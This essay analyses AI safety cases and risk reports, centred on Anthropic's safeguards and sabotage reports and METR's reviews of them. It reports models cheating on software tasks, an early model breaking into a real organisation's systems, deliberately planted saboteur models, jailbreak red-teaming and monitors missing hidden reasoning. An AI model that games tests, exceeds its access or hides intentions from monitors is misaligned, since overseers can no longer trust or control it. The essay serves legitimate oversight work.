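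This makes the dispute more specific, because a critic can question the six weeks or the 15 people. But the red team measures only the six weeks. Six of the claims in the imaginary case rest wholly or partly on expert judgement, including the claim that the harmful requests are representative and the claim that the risk model is cautious enough. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues call the risk model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They say that some of its assumptions are false, but that developers can make them all conservative. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly says that red-teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, but that relating this to overall risk needs more research.

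The method also relies on attackers being slow. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues simulate the sudden discovery of a way to defeat every safeguard. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a company that can fix the problem or restrict access within one month acts in time. A month would be far too long if a few answers were enough to cause the harm, a problem they leave open.

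### What Anthropic argued for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), published in redacted form, argues that the company's new protections met its own standard of being "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic thought nobody could reliably quantify the risk, so it interpreted the standard as a duty to identify the most likely routes to harm and put significant obstacles in the way. This falls short of a full safety case by Buhl and colleagues' definition, because a company could put up significant obstacles and still leave an unacceptable risk.

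The new classifiers were the main obstacle for attackers. Anthropic also used slower, more powerful monitoring, paid up to $26,000 for reported jailbreaks, and hired firms to watch for jailbreaks on sale. It was most worried about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly any question in a field. At the time, people could easily find these online for most models.

| Test | Result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
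| Public challenge to answer eight questions about chemical weapons | Of 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight, in about 50 hours on average | Earlier classifiers, and chemistry instead of biology |
| Known jailbreaks applied to 25 harmful biology questions, giving 10,000 test items | The release candidate blocked 99.7% | New jailbreaks |
| Retraining the classifiers on variations of past attacks | The success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53% | Attacks of a wholly new kind |
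| Trial in which 24 novices planned how to acquire a virus | Those using the safeguarded model with a jailbreak did no better than those with internet search | Eight people per group, and one jailbreak |

The challenge is good evidence that universal jailbreaks had become hard to make. It is weaker evidence about the product, as Anthropic acknowledges, because the company used smaller classifiers in production and aimed for fewer false alarms, both of which could make the classifiers easier to beat. Somewhat reassuringly, Anthropic found that the newer classifiers blocked 98.3% of a set of earlier successful attacks, compared with 93.1% for the older system.

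In the trial of novices, a third group used the model with no safeguards and did significantly better than the other two. This supports Anthropic's conclusion that the jailbreak made the model much less useful, especially since the jailbreak group had an extra day because of technical problems. But with eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbroken model over internet search. Anthropic also warns against assuming that other jailbreaks would degrade the model's answers as much.

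The argument depends most on Anthropic's assumption that a novice would need dozens of answers spread over weeks or months. Anthropic expected an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, or at most about 36 to 73 days a year. The gaps between those days would be a serious obstacle for a novice who needed help over that long a period, but only a minor inconvenience for one who could get a good plan in one afternoon and carry it out alone. Anthropic considered this second possibility, had no confident view of how likely it was, and provisionally left it out of the main analysis.

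Anthropic also considered six other ways an attacker could get lasting help, such as finding a private jailbreak, stealing a trusted customer's access or stealing the weights. It judged each unlikely, mostly by reasoning about what the attacker would have to do. It gave no probabilities, so readers can't tell how much risk the six together pose. Outsiders also can't check whether Anthropic tested the questions a real attacker would ask, because it kept the details of its threat models internal.

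### The arithmetic of confidence

Suppose a safeguards argument needs five claims to be true: the red team was as good as real attackers, it asked the right questions, the filters in use match those tested, the company will notice new jailbreaks, and it will fix them in time. A reviewer is 95% sure of each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If they aren't, the chance is still at least 75%, because five doubts of 5% add up to at most 25%. So a reviewer who is nearly convinced of every claim should still see up to a one in four chance that the argument fails. The model might be safe even if the argument fails, but the developer would not have shown it.

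Barrett and colleagues worked backwards from the conclusion of a small, seven-component part of Goemans and colleagues' cyber argument. To be 95% confident in that conclusion, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each component. They doubt that anyone could reach that level for judgements about the future, and a complete safety case has many more components.

Separate arguments for the same conclusion can strengthen a safety case. If an inability argument and a safeguards argument each have a 10% chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1%. But if the same mistake would make both fail, such as a wrong idea of how novices work, that chance could be as high as 10%, in which case the second argument would add nothing.

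Confidence in a safety case is different from the risk the case describes. Barrett and colleagues compare confidence to the reliability of a weather forecaster whose predictions of sunshine are right 19 times out of 20. For rare disasters, doubt about the argument can matter far more than the risk stated in it. Suppose a developer argues that the yearly risk is one in ten million, and a regulator is 95% sure that the argument is right. If the risk is one in 1,000 when the argument is wrong, the regulator's estimate of the overall yearly risk is about 0.05 × 1/1,000, or one in 20,000, which is 500 times the developer's figure.

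Barrett and colleagues tried to produce such percentages with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates and revise them over several rounds, but used language models in place of the experts. Anyone can rerun the process and see the reasoning, though that doesn't make the estimates right. The researchers conclude that credible numbers are very hard to produce, but that trying to produce them improves the safety case. It therefore seems worth doing the calculation without putting its result on the front page.

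Testing also supports less confidence than people tend to expect. If a safeguard fails at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. So after *n* trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below one in ten million takes about 30 million. The trials also have to resemble the situations that occur in real use.

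Anthropic's 10,000 blocked and unblocked test items don't meet these conditions. They were variations on 25 questions, so they were far from independent, and about 30 got through.

For an earlier study, Anthropic invited 405 red-teamers, of whom about 183 actively took part. None found a universal jailbreak that produced answers nearly as detailed as an unprotected model's. If each active participant counts as one trial, the success rate is probably below 3/183, or one in 61. But they spent a little over 3,000 hours in total, or roughly 16 hours each, whereas the four people who beat the public challenge each needed at least 33 hours. Their failure is therefore weak evidence about an attacker willing to spend a month. Attackers can also share what they find, so others may be able to use the first jailbreak that works.

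### What would reopen the case

A safety case should list the findings that would lead its author to withdraw it. Anthropic lists several for Opus 4, including evidence that attackers need less time with the model than Anthropic assumed, and a black market that pays more for jailbreaks than the company does. Its top reward of $26,000 comes to $520 an hour for someone who needs 50 hours to find a jailbreak, and Anthropic assumes that skilled people will take the reward instead of selling the jailbreak to someone who would misuse it. The company also promised to review the whole argument at least once a year, and to reconsider it before releasing a significantly different model or letting customers train the model further.

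If something important changes, a named officer must investigate and take "appropriate corrective action within 30 days". Anthropic gives examples of possible responses, such as stronger classifiers or higher rewards, but does not commit to them. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues' hypothetical developer makes a firmer promise to improve the safeguards or restrict access within one month if an evaluation predicts that the risk will pass *T*. An outsider could check whether the developer kept that promise.

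Goemans and colleagues want two procedures written in advance, one for revising the safety case and one for taking the system offline quickly. They also list the obvious defeater, that a company loses a lot of money when it withdraws a product. If the developer has published the weights, it can't withdraw the model, so the original argument has to cover dangers that nobody has noticed yet.

### Starting from the use and its setting

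All these arguments begin with the model and what it can do. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the University of York, argues that this is the wrong place to start. It proposes a "balanced, integrated and grounded" argument that first addresses who benefits from a system, who bears the risk and whether the people affected still have enough control over their own decisions. The argument then covers the whole system in its setting, including staff, other equipment and human oversight, and only after that the model.

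One of their examples is a model that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors knew that suddenly changing the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure could badly harm a patient. When researchers checked for this hazard, they found that the model recommended a large change in 35% of cases, whereas clinicians had made such a change in 3%. They altered the model's training to penalise these changes, which reduced the figure to 8%. A general test of the model's accuracy might not have revealed the problem, because finding it depended on knowing what would hurt a patient.

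The setting can also affect which safeguards work. In intensive care, nurses are supposed to wait for a written prescription before giving a drug, but in an emergency a doctor may order it verbally and write the prescription afterwards. An AI system that enforced the official rule could delay urgent treatment.

Habli and colleagues apply the same thinking to biological weapons in a footnote. A model can supply knowledge, but harm also requires a person who wants to cause it and has the resources to use that knowledge. On this view, a biological safety case should also cover who can buy DNA or get into a laboratory, and how filters affect scientists whose legitimate questions they block. That could lead to cheaper protection than another classifier. It would also make explicit a trade-off that Goemans and colleagues leave to whoever sets the acceptable level of risk.

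The approach suits a hospital buying a diagnostic tool better than a company releasing a chatbot, because the hospital can name its patients, staff and hazards, while the company can't list everything its users will do. Habli and colleagues accept that some abilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests, are a concern in any setting and that developers need to rule them out before anyone knows how people will use the model. Their argument for general-purpose models is largely Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues' four categories redrawn in GSN.

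A wider case can also be wrong in more ways. If the biological argument relies partly on gene-synthesis companies screening their orders, it could fail because one of them stopped screening, even if the model and its filters hadn't changed. The developer would have to monitor that screening and find a way to learn about problems at companies it doesn't control.

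## Reviewing a safety case

A reviewer reads the finished safety case and advises the decision-maker on whether to rely on it. The reviewer first checks that the scope matches how people use the system, then identifies the few claims the conclusion most depends on, looks for hazards the author left out and tries to find flaws in each step of the argument. For every piece of evidence, the reviewer asks whether it would have looked any different if the system were dangerous. Finally, the reviewer recommends accepting the case, accepting it with conditions or refusing it.

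Anthropic's *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* is a good document to practise on. It assesses the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, meaning harmful actions that the model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, and concludes that this risk is "very low, but not completely negligible" (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic published two reviews alongside the report, one by an internal team and one by METR. Samuel Bowman, a co-author, calls the report the first document from a frontier developer that could reasonably count as a safety case for this kind of misalignment.

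Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) avoided the term "safety case" in the title of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* because they were describing the existing level of risk, not arguing that it met a limit set in advance. They also couldn't agree on a precise probability. In its review, METR could therefore judge whether the risk was very low, but not whether it met a set limit.

### The argument Anthropic planned and the one it made

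Anthropic had meant to make three largely independent arguments: that the model was too weak to commit catastrophic sabotage, that it was not disposed to try, and that the company would catch it if it did. A catastrophe would then require all three to be wrong.

*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes why this proved unworkable. Current models are already capable enough to do a fair amount of harm if nobody is monitoring them. The argument about intentions almost worked, but the team couldn't rule out rare cases in which something in a single conversation makes the model depart from its normal character. Bowman thinks no frontier developer has all the monitoring it would need to argue convincingly that it would catch harmful behavior.

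The team instead listed nine routes by which sabotage could lead to catastrophe, including tampering with safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, stealing the model's own weights and distorting decisions inside a government. For each route, the team combined evidence from a few dozen smaller claims. Three general claims about Opus 4 supported most of the routes, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) graded each of them.

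| Claim about Opus 4 | Main evidence | METR's main doubt | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is unreliable at highly complex tasks | Clear errors on tasks that take more than tens of minutes of independent work | Very expensive tooling might make it reliable on hour-long software tasks | Agree |
| It can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks | Poor results on three tests of subtle sabotage | It may not need to write down simple harmful reasoning | Mostly agree |
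| It is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals | More than a dozen kinds of test, and hundreds of hours of people interacting with it | It may recognise tests | Mostly agree |

### Scope, weight and missing hazards

The report covered Opus 4 and its successor Opus 4.1. It expressly excluded Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had released by the time the report came out, so a board that wanted assurance about the company's current models in late October 2025 would have needed another document. According to Bowman, the work took about six months, most of it spent asking hundreds of people about who would notice if the model did something strange and how fast they would react.

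The scope of a review also includes whether the safeguards described in the document are the ones in operation. According to a security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier and raised its estimate of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as a result. A reviewer can't find a gap like that from the argument alone, so someone has to look at the logs.

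A reviewer can find out which claims matter most by removing one at a time and checking whether the conclusion still holds. METR complained that the pilot report made this hard because it didn't say which evidence would have changed its conclusion. But a reviewer can still trace how the three claims depend on each other. Anthropic trusted its tests of the model's goals largely because it thought the model couldn't hide those goals, and it thought that partly because the model was unreliable at complex tasks. If Opus 4 was better at concealment than Anthropic believed, the evidence about its goals would weaken too, and the original plan was supposed to avoid that dependence.

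METR also found gaps in the analysis of the nine routes. On safety research, the authors focused on whether the model could spoil particular experiments or code, and gave little attention to whether it could steer a team towards less useful work. They also didn't explain how they judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. METR thought this could matter because existing models might be capable of some sabotage if a company took no precautions.

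A reviewer who only checks the developer's list of hazards will tend to consider only the hazards on it. METR tried writing its own assessment instead. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside those companies.

### A question about training

Before writing its review, METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions and asked the company to confirm or deny each one. Some concerned whether anyone had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability, and whether the model had ever pretended to be less capable than it was during training. Several concerned the model's reasoning text, which it writes before it answers. Monitors read this text for signs of bad intentions, and they could miss those signs if training has taught the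 model to leave them out.

Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning text. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic attributed the mistake to internal miscommunication that it discovered only because of METR's questions, and says it has moved away from the practice in newer models.

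This was the review's most useful result, and it took no special insight into AI. METR wrote down what had to be true for the argument to work and asked whether it was. The correction also weakened the argument, because a model penalised in training for writing down bad intentions will produce reasoning text that shows none, even if it has them.

### Could the evidence have come out otherwise?

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has hidden dangerous goals, and tests then find none. If a dangerous model would have passed those tests half the time, the reviewer's estimate should fall to about 5%. If it would have passed nine times out of ten because it recognises tests, the estimate should fall only to about 9%.

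Anthropic had two answers to this worry. In one large set of automated tests, Opus 4 gave clear signs of knowing it was being tested in about 5% of conversations, and its behaviour didn't change much in those conversations. METR replied that a model could learn to recognise tests without mentioning it, so 5% could be an undercount. Anthropic also said that its auditors had twice found flaws that colleagues had deliberately trained into a model. METR wasn't surprised, since the planted flaws were broad, common and easy to trigger, and finding them shows little about whether auditors would find a subtle one.

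Planting a fault is still the right kind of test, because a review can fail it. In later work, researchers at Anthropic trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company, for instance by deleting data or making damaging code changes, to see whether the company's audits would expose them. These models sabotaged overtly, so they would be easier to catch than a model that was trying to stay hidden.

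METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. An earlier draft of its review listed 17 minor and six significant problems. After Anthropic's revisions, nine minor and three significant problems remained, and METR considered none serious enough to overturn the conclusion. The internal team disagreed with some of the framing but also accepted the conclusion.

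A regulator could reasonably have accepted this case with conditions, most of which METR had already recommended. Anthropic would have had to keep a proper record of incidents, test its monitors on models known to misbehave and avoid unnecessary pressure on the reasoning text. But no regulator was deciding whether to accept it, and Opus 4 had been on sale since May.

### The reviews of 2026

By February 2026 Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, and a new sabotage report with the same conclusion. METR agreed again, but with more reservations. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR marked itself "uncertain" about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. It expected the model to recognise many test scenarios as artificial, and it knew of bad behaviour the tests had missed. For example, Opus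 4.6 had cheated in more than 10% of runs on one set of long software tasks.

METR also objected to the evidence about the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. At first, three said this was likely and two said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after the company followed up, which left no one who thought it could be done. METR couldn't tell how much pressure the five had felt to change their answers.

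Anthropic told METR that methodological problems in a test of covert sabotage had, by contrast, probably made Opus 4.6 look more capable than it was. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected mistakes. That seems the right response, because an error is evidence of how carefully the developer checks its work, even when learning of it is reassuring about the model.

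METR's agreement rested partly on Opus 4.6 having been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is legitimate evidence, but a decision-maker can't have it before release. It also turned out to be weaker than it looked. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that its own search for security incidents had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that these transcripts showed an early version of Opus 4.6 gaining unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems in January, during a cybersecurity test that had accidentally been connected to the internet.

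This happened before the public release, so METR's statement was still true. But nobody had noticed the break-in for about seven months, so the lack of known incidents was poor evidence that none had occurred. METR had warned of this general problem in its 2025 review, when it advised Anthropic to put more effort into finding and documenting incidents.

A second review, published by METR (2026) in May, shows that a safety case can fail even when its conclusion is true. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed, mostly because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field. But it judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate and wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. Anthropic had also counted one missing survey answer as a "no" and overlooked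 the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

A reviewer should reject a case like that and ask for a better one, even if they believe its conclusion. If the developer carries the burden of proof, the reviewer shouldn't have to supply the proof. Accepting the case would also teach the developer that a survey is enough, and a survey might give the wrong answer for the next model.

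### What the York researchers found missing

METR checked whether Anthropic's argument held together. Feakins and colleagues ask whether arguments of this kind should be called safety cases at all. Researchers usually justify using safety cases for AI by pointing to their record in aviation, nuclear power and similar industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that this record doesn't support AI safety cases that leave out the methods those industries use.

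In established practice, the safety case comes after work on hazards. Engineers list the events that could cause harm, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and try to remove it. If they can't, they reduce the risk and record what they did in a log. Some risk always remains, and a named person, the risk owner, decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. The York authors find little of this in the AI literature, which tends to start from a model's dangerous abilities.

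The York researchers also find the AI literature unclear about what counts as a hazard. Engineers have long known that a model can end up pursuing a goal its designers didn't intend, but it is unclear whether that becomes a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage, or only when the model is deliberately scheming. Somebody has to decide, and the researchers think it matters who does if a regulator is going to judge the result.

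Some of the York authors' complaints are about how safety cases are constructed. In the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument to explain why the evidence supports it. A reviewer could challenge only the data there. The York authors also object to proposals for a separate safety case for each stage of training, because decisions made at one stage affect the risks at another.

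Their own case study, drawn in goal structuring notation, starts from the goal that a frontier system doesn't lead to catastrophic impact. They place two hazardous events under this goal: the model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, or it is deceptively aligned, meaning it behaves well to conceal other aims. They then divide the controls for each event into those applied during development, at deployment and afterwards.

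A worked example on weapons elsewhere in the paper begins with the training data. Models learn about weapons because the data contains material on them, and there is too much data for the developer to find and remove all of that material. The developer therefore trains the model to refuse harmful requests, adds another layer of protection because that training is imperfect, and asks the risk owner to accept the remaining risk. Because the argument starts with the data, a reviewer can ask why the developer didn't filter it more thoroughly, a question that is easy to miss when the argument starts from a finished model. In 2025, METR made the related suggestion that Anthropic explore removing discussions of scheming strategies from training data.

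The case study helps less with the hardest part of a review. Its evidence comes from published research on various models, so it shows how to structure an argument but not that any developer could complete one. It also doesn't settle how much residual risk is tolerable when the possible harm is human extinction. Feakins and colleagues note that ordinary risk assessment fails in this case because the severity is in effect infinite. They resort to the rule that Britain applies to offshore installations, which lets an operator stop reducing risk when further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. But if the harm has no upper limit, it is hard to see when an operator could stop.

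Anthropic's pilot report addresses some of this criticism, since it covers training incentives, monitoring and the company's own procedures as well as the model's abilities. The York criticism of its timing is plainly right, because Anthropic published the report five months after releasing the model.

### Confidence in words and in numbers

Reviewers have to say how sure they are, and Anthropic now includes confidence levels in the argument itself. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic attached a phrase such as "unlikely" or "somewhat likely" to most of its main claims. One was that the models were "very unlikely" to have a severe, widespread and undiscovered misalignment. Four weaker claims supported it, none using a stronger rating than "unlikely". They were based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an examination of the actual training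 and the results of the alignment tests.

Four such claims may not add up to "very unlikely" if one mistake, such as underestimating how often models recognise tests, could undermine several of them at once. This problem is harder to spot when likelihoods are given in words rather than numbers, so a reviewer should ask the author for a rough numerical range for each phrase and a list of the assumptions that several claims share.

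In early 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that companies probably won't manage to make a really convincing safety case if AI advances quickly. He meant a high-assurance case, which would show that a company's total contribution to existential risk over its lifetime is below about 0.25%. He put the chance that a frontier company would succeed at less than 20%, assuming that AI able to outperform top human experts at virtually all cognitive work arrives within four years.

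One obstacle is security. He thought such a case would require protection against the most determined operations of the most capable states, which no company was likely to achieve in that time. The other is scheming, in which a model secretly works towards its own goals. He thought there was about a 15% chance that all the evidence about scheming would turn out well, and even then he expected his estimate of the risk to fall only to around 3%. To get from 3% to 0.25%, a company would need further evidence that was about 13 times as likely to appear if the system were safe as if it were dangerous. Monitoring might provide some of that evidence, but he thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that even a tenfold reduction in risk would be infeasible without crippling the company commercially.

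AI could do some of the safety work. Greenblatt estimated that, on optimistic assumptions, this would add the equivalent of six years of research. But five of those years would come from systems powerful enough to need their own convincing safety cases, since a scheming model could sabotage the work.

He also predicted that a company without such a case would continue development anyway. He thought that a company more careful than its rivals often should continue, because it could use its models to reduce the danger its rivals pose. Where development will continue regardless, he preferred plain risk analysis to safety cases.

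Much of what has happened since fits Greenblatt's account. Anthropic has dropped its implied promise to pause, and one of Karnofsky's reasons was that there was no practical way to provide the strongest security in time. METR's doubts about whether tests can reveal hidden goals have grown as the models have improved. Even November's six-week delay fits, because Greenblatt expected companies to delay briefly for safety.

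He was too pessimistic about cooperation, at least as far as formal pledges go. He had seen almost no public interest in coordination among companies, but by October 2026 several had signed a White House accord that commits them to working with outside auditors or evaluators, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions. This is a much weaker commitment than pledging to stop if the auditors are unconvinced.

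His argument also allows that a safety case can be worth writing even if it falls far short of 0.25%. The pilot report did nothing to establish such a number, but work on it exposed the problem with the reasoning text. Bowman adds that it also revealed a fault in file permissions that nobody had been tracking, which was relevant to two or three of the nine routes. His central forecast has not been tested, because no company has yet had to make a case for a system as capable as the ones he described.

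### Too few reviewers

Reviewing a case like this takes someone who understands frontier models, knows how safety arguments fail, has access to confidential evidence and doesn't depend on the developer. Few people meet all four conditions. Most of those who know the models best work for the companies that build them. The York critique suggests that AI researchers often lack training in safety engineering, but it also accepts that many of safety engineering's quantitative methods may not carry over to AI.

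METR has done most of the published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small, too close to the company and too easily dismissed to do the job. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. SE Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards that accountants must follow.

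The criticism of METR's independence is fair as far as the formal rules go, but its reviews don't appear to favour Anthropic. It told Anthropic publicly that the evidence in one report was inadequate. The criticism of its authority is harder to answer, because METR can't stop a release. Anthropic also could have vetoed publication of METR's reviews of the February sabotage report and the August section on misalignment, but didn't.

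Even a willing reviewer has limited time and access. For the pilot review, METR wanted to interview Anthropic employees who hadn't seen the company's answers to its list of assumptions, to find out whether they would give the same answers, but it managed only one interview. METR has acknowledged that it had to take many of Anthropic's statements on trust, and that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

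AI models could do some of the reading, and Anthropic's August report includes a review by Claude. AI reviewers are cheap and can work without breaks, but a Claude model may share the blind spots of the models it is assessing, and a scheming model would have a reason to approve the safety case. When METR looked at Anthropic's use of AI to check training tasks for bad incentives, it recommended using several different models, ideally with people verifying their judgements.

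A weak review can be worse than none because readers may give it more weight than it deserves. Suppose a minister thinks a developer's safety case is 80% likely to be sound, and a reviewer then approves it. If the reviewer approves 95% of sound cases and 20% of unsound ones, the minister can now be 95% confident that the case is sound. If the reviewer lacks the time or independence to object, and so approves 80% of unsound cases instead of 20%, the minister's confidence should rise only to about 83%. Because both reviewers would send the same letter of approval, a minister could mistake the weak review for the strong one and put the chance that the case is unsound at 5% when it is about 17%.

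The best protection is for reviewers to publish the terms they worked under. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) open their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by calling it relatively lightweight. They state that they based it solely on the company's internal report and that Anthropic could have blocked it. A decision-maker who reads this knows that the reviewers did not check the evidence behind the report.

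## Publishing the evidence instead of arguing for safety

The shortage of qualified reviewers matters less if a developer publishes its evidence for anyone to examine. A virologist can review the biology results and a security engineer can review the monitoring without an invitation from the company. The developer may add its own view of the risk, but it doesn't have to persuade anybody before it goes ahead.

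| What a developer can publish | What it helps a reader judge | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | What the model can do | The developer picks the tests and decides how hard to try |
| Safeguards | What stands between the model and the harm | The description may not match what is running |
| Incidents | How the model and the company behave outside planned tests | Nobody can report an incident they never noticed |
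| Internal use of models | Dangers that exist before a release, or without one | Outsiders may not know that the model exists |
| Staff views | What the people closest to the work believe | Few answers, vague questions and pressure to conform |
| The developer's own estimate of risk | How the company weighs everything else | The company gains from a low estimate |

Outsiders can find out some of this for themselves by buying access to a model once it is on sale and testing it. But only the company knows what its staff do with an unreleased model, or what went wrong during its own tests, so disclosure adds the most information there.

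### System cards and risk reports

A system card is published with a model and mostly describes that model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8, issued in May 2026, reports a wide range of pre-release tests, including tests for chemical and biological weapons, automated research and high-stakes misalignment. It concludes overall that Opus 4.8 was no advance on the company's most capable model in those three dangers. A customer can learn a good deal about Opus 4.8 from the card, but a regulator who wants to know how dangerous the company's activities are as a whole would have to piece the answer together from many cards.

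A risk report is a periodic document that gathers the evidence for and against danger from all of a developer's relevant models and assesses the level of risk. Anthropic published its first in February 2026. Its July 2026 policy requires one every three to six months, whether or not the company has released anything. For each danger, the report must set out the evidence about the models, the safeguards in place and the risk that remains. It must also explain whether the company thinks the benefits justify that risk.

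The policy also requires each report to describe noteworthy cases in which Anthropic's safeguards departed from what the previous report described, and any safety goals the company missed. This is probably the most useful requirement, because it lets readers hold the company to what it said about its safeguards a few months earlier.

Another provision covers marginal risk, which is the risk one developer's system adds to what other developers' systems already pose. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk, even if rival models are just as dangerous. If the comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and the trust that helps oversee it must both approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it.

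The rules on internal models have a large gap. A report must cover every publicly available model, but it must cover an internal model only if the company decides that the model could pose significantly more risk, from misalignment or automated research, than models in earlier reports. Any internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically meets this test. Between reports, the company has 30 days to publish an analysis of such a model, but the 30 days begin when it reaches that decision, not when staff start using the model, so an outsider can't tell whether an analysis is late.

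The latest description of an internal safeguard could also be seven months old, because a report may describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may be six months away. Anthropic allows the 30 days because it wants the reports to be more thorough than system cards, and having to keep adding last-minute changes would make that hard.

Anthropic may redact material for reasons that include complying with the law and protecting intellectual property, public safety or privacy. It must disclose that each redaction exists and try to explain it briefly. At least 200 employees receive the full text. The policy once promised the full text to all staff with regular clearance, who now receive a minimally redacted version.

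### What readers learned from the August 2026 report

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026. The 186-page report describes the company as of 15 July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a security blogger's post, notes that Anthropic raised its rating for two of the four dangers it assessed, but neither went above "low". The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but Anthropic was less confident in it than before, partly because models had become too capable for the company's best tests.

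One of the increases came from the eleven-month gap in a classifier's coverage. The Next Web reported the scale in its headline, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. No outsider could have discovered the gap by testing the public product.

The report also disclosed Model 2, a model that Anthropic was using internally. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes it as apparently more powerful than Mythos, the company's best public model. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. On a general index of capability, Model 2 was only about a month's progress ahead. System cards accompany releases, so a model that the company never releases might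 never get one.

Readers could examine the argument as well as the facts. Anthropic organized its section on misalignment around eight claims. The first was that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and Anthropic conceded that many of the others would fail if this one were false. Mowshowitz largely accepted the first claim for now, but rejected the claim that the company had considered enough ways for things to go wrong. He argued that defending against eight listed routes to disaster is little evidence of how a company would handle a ninth.

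Mowshowitz was also able to check one of Anthropic's claims against an earlier disclosure. Anthropic argued that its monitoring would probably catch serious misbehaviour, but two weeks earlier it had admitted that models had broken into real systems during its tests, and that it had found out only when it went back through old records. But he found several of the claims about how Anthropic trained its models hard to evaluate from outside, because the evidence is inside the company.

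The final rating involved a judgement that readers could see but not check. According to Mowshowitz, the eight claims implied a "very low" risk, and Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain. Axios reports that Anthropic cited the recent cybersecurity incidents. According to a review by Claude that Anthropic printed in the report, senior people had argued both for and against the change.

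Claude spent 24 minutes on its review, according to The Next Web. It complained that one section was more reassuring than the full record supported, and that Anthropic had fully redacted an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the model's alignment. Claude thought the company could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. The public therefore knows that the report omits an important incident, but does not know what it was.

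Mowshowitz had been sceptical of risk reports but changed his mind because Anthropic had revealed alarming things that it could have kept quiet. He added the condition that the company isn't silently leaving out the worst, but nothing in a published report can establish that.

### Greenblatt's case for risk reports

Greenblatt, who doubted that companies could write convincing safety cases in time, also thinks they shouldn't make safety cases the focus of what they publish. In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he proposes a report on the evidence about present and near-future catastrophic risk. It would cover incidents, mistakes, broken commitments and dangers that nobody has enough evidence to rule out. The report should give readers all the significant inside information that helps them estimate the risk, but the company wouldn't have to state a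 level of risk itself.

His main reason is that, like Leveson, he thinks having to argue for safety biases the people who write the document. He expects this bias to be worse in AI because a company probably wouldn't stop if it failed to make a good case. The writers then feel pressure to make the company look good, and a weak argument has little consequence for the company. He admits that people writing a risk report could also feel pressure to play down bad news, but he thinks it helps to ask them explicitly for the strongest arguments on both sides.

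He also wants the report to include interviews with employees about the risks they see, but such views are hard to collect well. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticises the staff survey in Anthropic's February report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cites METR research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

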